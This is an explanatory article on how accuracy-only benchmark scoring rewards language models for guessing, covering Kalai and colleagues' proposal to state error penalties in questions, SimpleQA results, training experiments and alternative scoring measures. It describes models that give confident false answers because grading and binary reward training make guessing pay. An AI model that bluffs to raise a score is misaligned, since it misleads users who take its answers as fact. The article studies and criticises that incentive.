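# Penalizing Wrong Answers in AI Benchmarks: The Proposals, Who Adopted Them, and Whether Models Changed

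## Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for grading responses, that researchers use to compare AI models. Leaderboards usually rank models by a single figure per benchmark (the headline metric), which developers also advertise when they release a model. For most benchmarks the headline metric is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Accuracy treats a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", since neither is correct. Several groups of researchers have proposed deducting points for wrong answers, as some school and university entrance exams do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, made the central proposal and argued that the usual grading is one reason language models keep making things up. *Nature* published a revised version in April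 2026.

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from a Chinese developer, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Declining to answer, as they had asked the model to do if it didn't know, is called abstention.

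A model sometimes has nothing better than a guess because of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the text of an enormous corpus. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but a person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that saw it once or never in training can learn only what birthdays look like. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, compares this to asking an image classifier to identify a pet's date of birth from a photograph. Later stages of training could still teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, and the argument about grading concerns why they so often fail to.

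### What a guess is worth

Binary grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, abstention included. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, then

expected score of answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and expected score of abstaining = 0.

So a guess never scores worse than an abstention, and on average it scores better whenever p is above zero. Someone who guesses birthdays at random is right about once in 365 tries. Over 1,000 such questions, they would earn between two and three points on average, with no penalty for the roughly 997 false answers. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing would earn about 250 points.

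Kalai and colleagues state this in general form as their Observation 1. If a test-taker knows that grading is binary but has not seen the answer key, some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about the key. There are finitely many possible responses, and at least one that is not an abstention is correct. The test-taker's probabilities that each answer is correct must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. That answer has a positive expected score, while an abstention always scores zero.

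The proof is trivial, as the authors say, but the result is useful because it assumes so little about the model. Even a perfectly calibrated model, whose confidence always matches how often it is right, does best by answering when it gives itself a 1% chance of being right. A model with access to a search engine will have fewer gaps in its knowledge, but the same calculation applies when a search turns up nothing. The preprint describes two models with identical knowledge. Model A admits uncertainty and never hallucinates, but Model B gets the higher score because it guesses wherever A would abstain.

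The result assumes that each question has a correct answer other than "I don't know". Some benchmarks deliberately include questions that do not. In one example from the Bias Benchmark for QA, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing, and the model must say who probably planted the bomb. The text gives no grounds for choosing, and the answer key lists not knowing as the correct answer. Such questions test whether a model recognises an unanswerable question, but they do not help with the much more common case of a question that has an answer the model lacks.

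### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

OpenAI compared two of its smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

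GPT-5-thinking-mini attempted 48% of the questions and got almost half of those right. The older model attempted 99% and got about a quarter right. It answered 51 percentage points more of the questions, but its accuracy across the whole test was only 2 points higher. If the two models knew roughly the same things, which nobody has established, about one in 25 of the additional answers was right.

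The 2-point lead in accuracy is small. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published a month before the post, reports 23.4% accuracy for o4-mini, with the same 75.0% of answers wrong. On a test of four thousand questions, sampling error is around two thirds of a point for each model, so a reader could fairly call the two models tied on accuracy. The 49-point gap in wrong answers is far too large to be noise, but accuracy does not measure it.

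The model card also shows o4-mini's pattern in two models that OpenAI released for anyone to download. Both answered the questions without web access. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, got 6.7% right and 91.4% wrong, so it attempted nearly all of them. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, got 16.8% right and 78.2% wrong.

The figures show that accuracy can hide a very large difference in behaviour, but they don't show what caused it. The models differ in size, training data and much else, and OpenAI did not compare versions of the same model trained under different scoring rules.

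### How ten popular benchmarks treat an abstention

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks to check whether influential tests reward guessing. They selected them from four leaderboards as they stood in June 2025. Two of these leaderboards cover collections that others had curated. The Capabilities leaderboard of HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) has five benchmarks, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, has six. Three benchmarks appear on both, which leaves eight. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, are prominent enough to have their own leaderboards.

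| Benchmark | Task | Leaderboard | Credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | HELM, Open LLM | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects, multiple choice | HELM, Open LLM | None |
| IFEval | Writing to checkable instructions | HELM, Open LLM | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | HELM | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real user chats | HELM | Partial |
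| BBH | 23 hard tasks, multiple choice or exact match | Open LLM | None |
| MATH, Level 5 | Competition mathematics | Open LLM | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning, multiple choice | Open LLM | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing software from GitHub issues | Its own | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions from dozens of fields | Its own | None |

Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading and give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade each response from 1 to 10, but the authors doubt that this rewards honesty about uncertainty. The rubric gives 3 to 4 to a response that fails to help the user in any meaningful way, which fairly describes "I don't know". It gives 5 to 6 to a fair response with some issues, which can include factual errors and hallucinations. A grader that followed the rubric would therefore score a partly invented answer above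 an honest "I don't know". This conclusion is based on the rubric's wording; the authors did not measure how the grading model scores abstentions in practice.

Using language models as graders can also reward guessing. Several of the mathematical benchmarks need a grader that can recognize 1.5 and 3/2 as the same answer, and that grader is usually a language model. Such graders sometimes accept long, incorrect solutions, so a bluff can earn the point even when it is wrong, while an abstention earns nothing.

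Humanity's Last Exam comes closest to accounting for uncertainty, because it publishes a calibration error next to accuracy. This compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, and in mid-2025 most models had errors above 70%. But the ranking went by accuracy, and the preprint points out that calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence would have a calibration error of zero. The incentive to guess was also largest on this benchmark. No listed model had reached 30% accuracy, so each could have either abstained or guessed on more than 70% of the questions without losing a point.

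The survey covers ten benchmarks picked for prominence, which is the right criterion because the argument is about the scores that get attention. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI had published results on those three, IFEval and MATH. However, the ten are not a random sample of the hundreds of benchmarks in the field, and HELM's larger collection includes some that accept "I don't know". Abstaining also fits poorly with a few of the ten. IFEval, for example, might ask for a summary of more than 300 words with no commas, and it is hard to see what a model would be uncertain about. Parts of the list are also dated, since the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025.

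### How a score gets into a model

In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala summarized the argument by asking why a model would ever say "I don't know" if that gets the same penalty as an error. Taken literally, this skips a step. Observation 1 describes a test-taker who wants points, but a language model taking a benchmark usually hasn't been told how it will be scored and has no stake in the result. The grading rule can affect what the model does only if someone has built the rule into it beforehand, which can happen in two ways.

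Training is one way accuracy scoring affects models. Developers refine models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the program awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the model is trained on the same rule the benchmark uses, whether or not anyone had the benchmark in mind.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this reward on two small open models, using NaturalQuestions, a standard set of factual questions. The algorithm samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With this reward, no group makes abstaining more likely. If every response is wrong or an abstention, all of them score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If at least one is correct, every abstention scores below the average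 and becomes less likely.

After training, both models stopped abstaining entirely, on NaturalQuestions and on three other question sets that weren't used in training. On all four sets, wrong answers rose for Qwen2.5-7B and fell for Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, with only a prompt inviting it to abstain when unsure, Qwen abstained on 32.5% of NaturalQuestions and answered 44.5% wrongly. After training, it answered 63.0% wrongly, while its correct answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%. Llama's wrong answers on NaturalQuestions fell from 55.3% to 43.7%, because it had abstained on only 6.0% of the questions before training and its accuracy rose by more than 6 percentage points.

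A binary reward can eliminate abstention and still reduce errors if the model rarely abstained to begin with. Gao and colleagues also eliminated abstention without any reward, by fine-tuning both models on correct answers alone, because the models saw only questions followed by answers. After this training, 60.0% of Llama's answers and 69.9% of Qwen's were wrong. These models have seven and eight billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the leading systems, so the result demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't show how much of it occurs at any large developer.

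Accuracy scoring also encourages guessing through selection. A developer typically trains many versions of a model, with different data or settings, and chooses which to develop further and which to release. If the choice depends on accuracy, versions that guess will tend to beat versions that abstain, even if no reward in training resembled the benchmark. OpenAI describes this kind of pressure when it writes that accuracy-only scoreboards motivate developers to "build models that guess rather than hold back", though it grants that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

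Reforming public benchmarks would relieve the pressure on developers to select models by accuracy, which lasts as long as customers, journalists and rival laboratories compare models that way. A developer can change its own training reward without such a reform. The selection pressure is harder to document than the training reward because developers seldom publish the versions they rejected. The preprint infers it from the incentives, which evidently aren't always decisive, since OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it scored slightly below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy.

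## How a penalty sets the point at which answering pays

Guessing stops being free once a wrong answer costs points. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. If an answer has probability p of being correct, then

expected score of answering = p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

An abstention scores 0, so answering pays only when p(1 + L) is greater than L. Dividing both sides by 1 + L gives the rule:

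answer if p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

The number t is the confidence threshold. A test designer can also pick the threshold first and calculate the penalty from it, using L = t/(1 − t). To discourage answers that are less than 90% likely to be right, the designer has to deduct 9 points for each wrong answer.

| Error penalty (L) | Confidence threshold (t) | Expected score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right | Expected score of an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
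|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Binary grading has no penalty, so its threshold is zero. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues mistakenly give 2 as the penalty for a threshold of 0.75. Their formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two thirds. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use 3 in the revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

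Very high thresholds need very large penalties (99 points for a threshold of 99%), which magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), had a third person answer 1,000 of its questions. They estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty, for instance because a question has two defensible answers. If the key marked a flawless model wrong on 3% of questions, the model would score 0.97 with no penalty, 0.88 at a penalty of 3 and 0.70 at a penalty of 9, and at a penalty of 99 it would do better to abstain on every question.

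### Rescoring the two SimpleQA models

OpenAI's figures for o4-mini (24% correct, 75% wrong, 1% abstained) and GPT-5-thinking-mini (22%, 26% and 52%) are enough to work out what each would have scored under a penalty. These are points per 100 questions:

| Error penalty (L) | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | 24 − 75 = −51 | 22 − 26 = −4 |
| 3 | 24 − 225 = −201 | 22 − 78 = −56 |

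The two models' ranking flips where 24 − 75L = 22 − 26L, so L = 2/49, or about 0.04. At that penalty, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 2/51, or about 4%, which is also the success rate of o4-mini's additional answers. With any larger penalty, those answers lower its score overall.

Small differences in accuracy change the penalty at which the two models' ranking flips. It falls to about 0.03 if o4-mini's accuracy is 23.4%, as OpenAI's gpt-oss model card reports. When Kalai and colleagues ran both models again for the 2026 paper, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while the newer model got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. With those results, the ranking flips at about 0.08. All three values are far below any penalty an examiner would likely choose.

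Rescoring applies the penalty to answers the models had already given. Neither model was told about a penalty, and either might have answered fewer questions if it had been. Both score below zero at a penalty of 1, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

### Credit for abstaining

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p, while abstaining always earns t, so answering gives a higher expected score only if p > t.

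The two schemes differ only by a linear rescaling. Subtracting t from each abstention-credit score (1, t and 0) and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t), which is −L, for a wrong answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, writes the conversion as R = t + (1 − t)U, where U is a model's average score with the penalty and R is its average with the credit.

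At a threshold of 0.75, GPT-5-thinking-mini would get 22 points for its correct answers and 39 for its 52 abstentions, a total of 61 per 100 questions. The formula gives the same figure from its penalized score of −56, since 75 + 0.25 × (−56) = 61. The older o4-mini would get just under 25. A model that abstained on every question would get 75, so 61 is still below the score for answering nothing, though it looks much better than −56.

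The two scales are equivalent at a single threshold, but they could rank the same models differently if a benchmark averages over several. On the penalty scale, the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times as large at L = 9 as at L = 1, so the strictest threshold dominates the average. On the credit scale, a wrong answer scores 0 at every threshold.

The equivalence also assumes that the test-taker cares only about the expected score. Kalai and colleagues used abstention credit in their 2026 experiments because they thought its incentives were easier to understand.

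### The measures in use

Penalized scoring is one of several ways to combine correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions into a score. In the table below, c is the share of questions a model answers correctly, w is the share it answers wrongly, and a is the share it abstains on.

| Measure | Formula | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c | 24% | 22% | 0% |
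| Net score | c − w | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | w/(w + a) | 99% | 33% | 0% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | c/(c + w) | 24% | 46% | Undefined |
| F-score | 2c/(1 + c + w) | 24% | 30% | 0% |

Every measure except accuracy puts GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. They often disagree about other models, though, and each can mislead in its own way.

Net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, which sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence. That threshold can't suit every use because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. Very different models can also get the same net score. On a test of 100 questions, a model that answers only 5, all correctly, has a net score of 5, and so does a model that gets 50 right and 45 wrong.

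A model that always abstains has a net score of 0, which can be a good result if the questions are hard. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, ranks models by net score. In the *AA-Omniscience* paper, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) calculated that a model that always abstained would have come fourth out of the 36 they tested. Even the most cautious of those 36 attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

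Higher penalties can make this problem worse. Wei and colleagues published SimpleQA results for eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic. At a penalty of 1, OpenAI's o1-preview, which had the highest accuracy (42.7%), would come first with −5.4 points per 100 questions. At a penalty of 3, Claude 3 Sonnet would come first with −52.2, although it got only 5.7% of the questions right and abstained on 75.0%. When every model answers too often, a large penalty mostly rewards the one that answers least. A penalized score is therefore hard to interpret without accuracy and coverage, the share of questions a model chooses to answer.

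Artificial Analysis defines hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't correct. It estimates how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer, but not how often it lacks the right answer. Suppose that out of 100 questions, one model gets 80 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 10, while another gets 20 right and 40 wrong and abstains on 40. Both have a hallucination rate of 50%, but a user of the second model would see four times as many false answers.

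The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. If the weaker model learned the answers to 20 of the questions on which it used to abstain, it would have 40 right, 40 wrong and 20 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise from 50% to 67%, although the number of wrong answers stayed the same.

The hallucination rate is the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers, which is easy to confuse with the share of its answers that are wrong. Jackson and colleagues report an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Since 84% of its responses were not correct, it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly (26% of 84%). It therefore gave more wrong answers than right ones, even though its hallucination rate was one of the lower ones on the benchmark.

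Accuracy on attempted questions measures the share of answers that are right, but it gives no credit for answering more questions. A model that attempts one question and gets it right scores 100%.

Wei and colleagues combined this figure with ordinary accuracy in an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two. It is low if either number is low, so a model can't get a good F-score by answering very few questions or by guessing at all of them. In their results, GPT-4o has a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (38.4% against 35.0%) but a lower net score (−22.6 against −7.2).

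The F-score still encourages guessing. Suppose a model has attempted A out of N questions and got C right, so its F-score is 2C/(N + A). If it attempts one more question, with probability p of being right, its expected F-score becomes 2(C + p)/(N + A + 1). This is higher whenever p > C/(N + A), which is half its previous F-score.

So GPT-4o would gain from any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right. For Claude 3 Haiku, with an F-score of 8.2%, the threshold is about 4%. The threshold is lower for models that score worse, and even for a nearly perfect model it is only about 50%. Wei and colleagues proved the weaker result that a guess with a better than even chance of being right always raises the expected score. They credited the point to Adam Kalai, who later led the 2025 preprint.

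*Chinese SafetyQA* (2024), a benchmark of short factual questions about safety, defines the F-score in the same way but calls it "accuracy" in the rest of the paper, which adds to the confusion.

All of these measures also depend on how the grader defines an abstention. On SimpleQA, an answer is still graded as correct or wrong if the model hedges it, but a vague reply can count as not attempted. If the key gives 120,000 citations for a paper, "around 100,000" is an abstention, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the key.

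### Scoring stated confidence

A different approach is to ask the model for an answer and a percentage confidence. To calculate calibration error, evaluators group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right.

The 2026 paper describes a model that is always wrong, always states 0% confidence, and so has no calibration error. It also describes a model that answers everything correctly but always states 0% confidence, which gives it a calibration error of 100% even though it never hallucinates. A model that gets 24% of questions right and states 24% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated too, but its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so it is no help in deciding which questions to answer.

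The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. The model that states 24% every time gets 0.18, which is worse than the score of a model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. But the model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence still gets a perfect 0.

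The Brier score is closely related mathematically to the penalized scores. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Moon notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of scores at single thresholds, apart from scaling and a term that depends only on correctness.

For the Brier score the mixture is simple. Suppose a model gives an answer whenever its stated confidence, s, exceeds t, and average its abstention-credit score evenly over every threshold from 0 to 1. If its answer is right, the average is 1 − (1 − s)²/2. If its answer is wrong, the average is (1 − s²)/2. Over a whole test this comes to

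average score = (1 + accuracy − Brier score)/2,

where accuracy is the share of its answers that would be right if it answered everything. The model that is always wrong with 0% confidence gets 0.5, the same as a model that always abstains, and a model that is always right with full confidence gets 1. The Brier score alone can't separate them, because it leaves out the accuracy term.

A model's stated confidence may also not match how it answers in ordinary use. It can report 30% confidence when asked for a number and still give the same answer without hedging to a user who doesn't ask. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that models' stated confidence rose with their accuracy but was consistently too high. They also asked each question 100 times and compared how often a model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. o1-preview was roughly calibrated by this test.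 The two methods can disagree, and neither tests whether a model will abstain.

### Chow's reject rule

The idea of a threshold for answering goes back to machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading a smudged character as a decision problem. The designer assigns a loss to each possible result, and the best system minimizes the expected loss. Chow also considered minimizing errors for a given rejection rate, which is the share of characters the machine declines to classify.

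*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the optimal rule for rejecting an input and describes the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restates the rule for two classes. The classifier chooses the more probable class, but rejects the input if that class's probability is below a threshold t. The relative penalties for an error and a rejection determine t.

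*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the modern form, in which an error costs 1, a correct classification costs 0 and a rejection costs r, a value between 0 and 1. If p is the probability of being correct, classifying has an expected cost of 1 − p, so it is better than rejecting when p > 1 − r. This is equivalent to abstention credit, with costs in place of points. A rejection cost of 0.25 gives a threshold of 0.75, the same as an error penalty of 3.

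The rule doesn't require an exact probability. If the penalty for a rejection is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, and the decision is the same whether the classifier's probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A language model likewise needs only to tell whether its probability of being correct is above or below the threshold.

In Chow's setting, though, the system calculates a probability for each class and the designer applies the threshold to it. A language model's reply is itself the decision to answer or abstain, and there may be no reliable probability behind it. An engineer can also estimate the cost of having someone read the characters that a character reader rejects, but most benchmarks aren't designed for a particular user, so their designers have no obvious way to decide how much an abstention should count against a model.

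### Negative marking in exams

Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC contests of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE tests.

These exams mostly set much lower thresholds than researchers now discuss for language models. The old SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, which gives a threshold of 0.25/1.25, or 20%. That equals the chance of a blind guess being right, so blind guessing neither gained nor lost points on average, and a student who could rule out even one option gained on average by guessing. The AMC 10 and AMC 12 contests use abstention credit instead, with 6 points for a correct answer, 1.5 for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer. This sets the threshold at 25%, slightly above chance on five options.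 Both scoring rules are meant to cancel out luck, and a student who is 30% sure still does best by answering.

The College Board, which runs the SAT, dropped the penalty when it redesigned the test in 2016. It said that simpler scoring would encourage students to give their best answer to every question.

Research on test-takers had also found a fairness problem. The threshold formula assumes that people maximize their expected score, but a risk-averse student who is 30% sure may leave a question blank even though answering would raise that score. In an experiment published in 2014 by the economist Katherine Baldiga, participants answered SAT practice questions. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but under a small penalty women skipped significantly more questions than men, although they knew the material equally well. Differences in attitude to risk explained less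 than half of the gap. Participants who skipped questions scored worse than others with the same knowledge.

Penalizing wrong answers makes a score reflect willingness to guess as well as knowledge, which is a defect in an exam meant to measure only knowledge. The objection is weaker for language models. Their wrong answers, unlike a student's on an exam, may mislead the person who asked, so their willingness to guess is worth measuring. Developers can also change that willingness through training. Still, a single penalized score mixes the two traits, and a model could lose points through excessive caution as well as ignorance.

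### Machine tests before September 2025

Several tests of question-answering systems gave credit for abstaining or deducted points for errors well before the OpenAI preprint. From about 2009, the question-answering tasks at CLEF, a European series of evaluations for search and language systems, used a measure called c@1. It gives each unanswered question partial credit equal to the system's accuracy on the whole test. In the notation above, the score is c(1 + a). GPT-5-thinking-mini would score 33% on this measure and o4-mini 24%. Because the credit grows with accuracy, a system that abstains on every question scores zero, and a weak system gains from guesses that would lower a strong system's score, as with the F-score.

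SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test that Stanford researchers released in 2018, added more than 50,000 questions that their passages don't answer. A system gets full credit for leaving these blank but none for leaving an answerable question blank, however unsure it is, so the test mainly rewards recognizing unanswerable questions.

Other tests applied an explicit penalty. In 2022, researchers working on visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about images, proposed a measure called effective reliability. A correct answer earns the usual credit, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses an amount the evaluator chooses. CRAG, a 2024 benchmark for models that retrieve documents before answering, uses net score with half points added: 1 for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one, 0 for a missing one and −1 for a wrong one.

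The SimpleQA paper came closest to the later proposal. After explaining the F-score's weakness, Wei and colleagues suggested deducting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, which they described as a metric without a loophole. They noted that with a penalty of 9, a model would need to get at least 90% of its attempted questions right to score above zero, and that none of the models they tested did. But they called the choice of penalty "somewhat arbitrary", and their results table gives the F-score but no penalized score.

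Two later benchmarks in the same style, *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) and *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025), use SimpleQA's five metrics, none of which is a penalized score. The metrics are the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and not attempted, accuracy on attempted questions, and the F-score.

### Why penalties stayed marginal

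These precedents had little effect on the scores developers and leaderboards used to compare language models. The preprint's review of ten prominent benchmarks found none with an error penalty. According to the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on the field that the preprint quotes, hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". That observation doesn't establish why adoption was low. The explanations below are plausible inferences from how the tests work, but nobody appears to have tested them.

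Most of the penalties and abstention credits were in specialized tests. A developer's model could do badly on one of those and still lead on the tests that score accuracy, which were far more common. Kalai and colleagues argue that even an ideal hallucination benchmark would have this problem, because a model that abstained appropriately would score better on that benchmark but worse on the rest.

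Leaderboards and announcements also favour a single familiar number. SimpleQA was designed to distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, but according to the 2026 paper, accuracy often serves as its headline metric anyway. Penalized scores are also unattractive for advertising. All eight models in the original SimpleQA results would have scored below zero at a penalty of 1, and a developer that can report 43% accuracy has little reason to publish a score of −5 instead.

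The hardest obstacle may be that the choice of penalty is arbitrary, as Wei and colleagues acknowledged. The right penalty depends on the question, the application and the user, so developers have no natural value to agree on. A developer who thinks errors do little harm will build a model that answers more questions than one built by a developer who thinks they do a lot, and each model will look worse on the other developer's test. As the preprint notes, if models aren't told the penalty, no single model can be best at every penalty unless it is always correct.

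## OpenAI's proposal to state the penalty in the question

Deducting points for errors without telling the model changes its score but can't change its answers. In the September 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the confidence threshold in the question. They also proposed doing this in benchmarks already in use, instead of building more tests for hallucination. They acknowledged that error penalties were well known and presented only these two proposals as new.

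### The wording of the instruction

The instruction would go at the end of each question or in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's question. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. It also states that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The preprint suggests values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 for t. If t were 0, the instruction would tell the model to make its best guess, as if it were sitting an exam.

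Because the wording includes both the threshold and the penalty, the two have to agree. If a benchmark copied the preprint's mistaken penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, a model following the instructions would withhold an answer it was 70% sure of, even though giving that answer would score higher on average.

Most earlier researchers left the penalty out of the instructions. The preprint cites one exception, a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues, whose "risk-informing" prompts stated the penalty for a mistake. SimpleQA is more typical. Wei and colleagues wrote that an ideal model would answer as many questions correctly as possible and not attempt those it wasn't confident about. But a model taking the test isn't given a threshold, so "confident" could mean 50% sure or 95% sure.

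Stating the threshold is also meant to address the problem that no penalty is obviously right. A developer could fairly object to a hidden penalty. Kalai and colleagues argue that if the instructions state the threshold, it can be somewhat arbitrary or even random and the grading will still be objective.

### One model for every threshold

Stating the threshold also makes it possible for one model to be best at every penalty, which a hidden penalty generally rules out. An invented example shows why. Suppose a model can tell how likely each of its answers is to be right. On a test of 100 questions, it is 95% sure of 40 answers, 60% sure of 30 and 20% sure of the other 30. If the developer doesn't know the penalty, it has to settle on one policy for when the model should answer. These are the expected scores:

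| Policy | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 62 | 38 | 62 | 24 | −52 | −280 |
| Answer if more than 50% sure | 56 | 14 | 56 | 42 | 14 | −70 |
| Answer if more than 75% sure | 38 | 2 | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |
| Follow the stated threshold | Varies | Varies | 62 | 42 | 32 | 20 |

Each fixed policy scores lower than another at some penalty. A model with the same knowledge that adjusts to the stated threshold gets the highest score in every column.

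The preprint says that a single model "may be best across all thresholds", but this isn't guaranteed, even when every threshold is stated. One model might answer more questions correctly while another is better at abstaining when its answer would be wrong. The first could then lead at a threshold of 0 and the second at 0.9.

### Behavioral calibration

Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if it does what the last row of the table describes. At every stated threshold, it answers when its probability of being right is above the threshold and abstains when it is below. (The preprint's own definition has this backwards and tells the model to abstain when its probability is *greater* than the target, but the rest of the argument makes the intended meaning clear.)

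An evaluator asks the same questions at several thresholds and compares how many answers were right and wrong at each. Unlike in ordinary calibration, the model doesn't have to state its confidence as a percentage. In the example above, the model gives 70 answers at a threshold of 0.5, and 80% of them are right. At 0.75 it gives 40 answers, and 95% are right. Both accuracy rates exceed their thresholds, but a model that answered only a few very easy questions would pass that test too.

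The answers that the model gives at 0.5 but withholds at 0.75 are more informative. Of these 30 answers, 18 (60%) are right. If the model follows the thresholds and judges its own chances accurately, this share must fall between 50% and 75%. A share of 40% would mean that it was answering too freely at 0.5, and a share of 90% would mean that it was too cautious at 0.75. The preprint doesn't describe this check explicitly, but it follows from the definition.

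Auditing behaviour also avoids a problem with inferring a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to text. A model can word the same fact in a huge number of ways, so the probability it assigns to any one sentence is a poor measure of how likely the fact is to be true.

The preprint also describes the goal more broadly as giving the most useful response in which the model has at least t confidence. A model asked for Kalai's birthday might be 90% sure of "sometime in autumn" but not of any specific date. A benchmark that accepts only a date would give "sometime in autumn" no credit, so evaluators would have to change the grading as well as the instructions to reward it.

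The preprint reported no test of the proposal and left open whether existing models were behaviorally calibrated.

### Why change the main benchmarks?

Kalai and colleagues compare hallucination with the overuse of "Certainly" at the start of a reply. A developer can fix that habit with a single test, because dropping the word doesn't significantly affect a model's other scores. Reducing guesses, however, lowers a model's scores on benchmarks that score accuracy. Kalai and colleagues say in the post accompanying the preprint that there are hundreds of these benchmarks.

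So they proposed adding the thresholds to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench. SWE-bench gives a model one of 2,294 software problems reported on GitHub and runs tests to see whether the model's patch fixes it. The problems and tests would stay the same, but with a stated threshold and penalty, a model would score better by reporting that it had no fix than by submitting a patch it rated as likely to fail. Whether penalties make sense for coding tests is disputed.

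### What changed in the *Nature* version

*Nature* received the manuscript on 1 July 2025, two months before the preprint came out, and published the paper online on 22 April 2026. The revised paper introduces the term "open rubric" for any question that makes clear to the test-taker how errors and abstentions will be scored. Most questions leave this out and so have a closed rubric.

Besides thresholds, the term "open rubric" covers questions with no penalty for wrong answers, if they tell the model that only correct answers earn credit and that it should therefore guess when unsure. Scoring by accuracy alone becomes one of several settings for the test, and a model that normally abstains when unsure can still compete under it.

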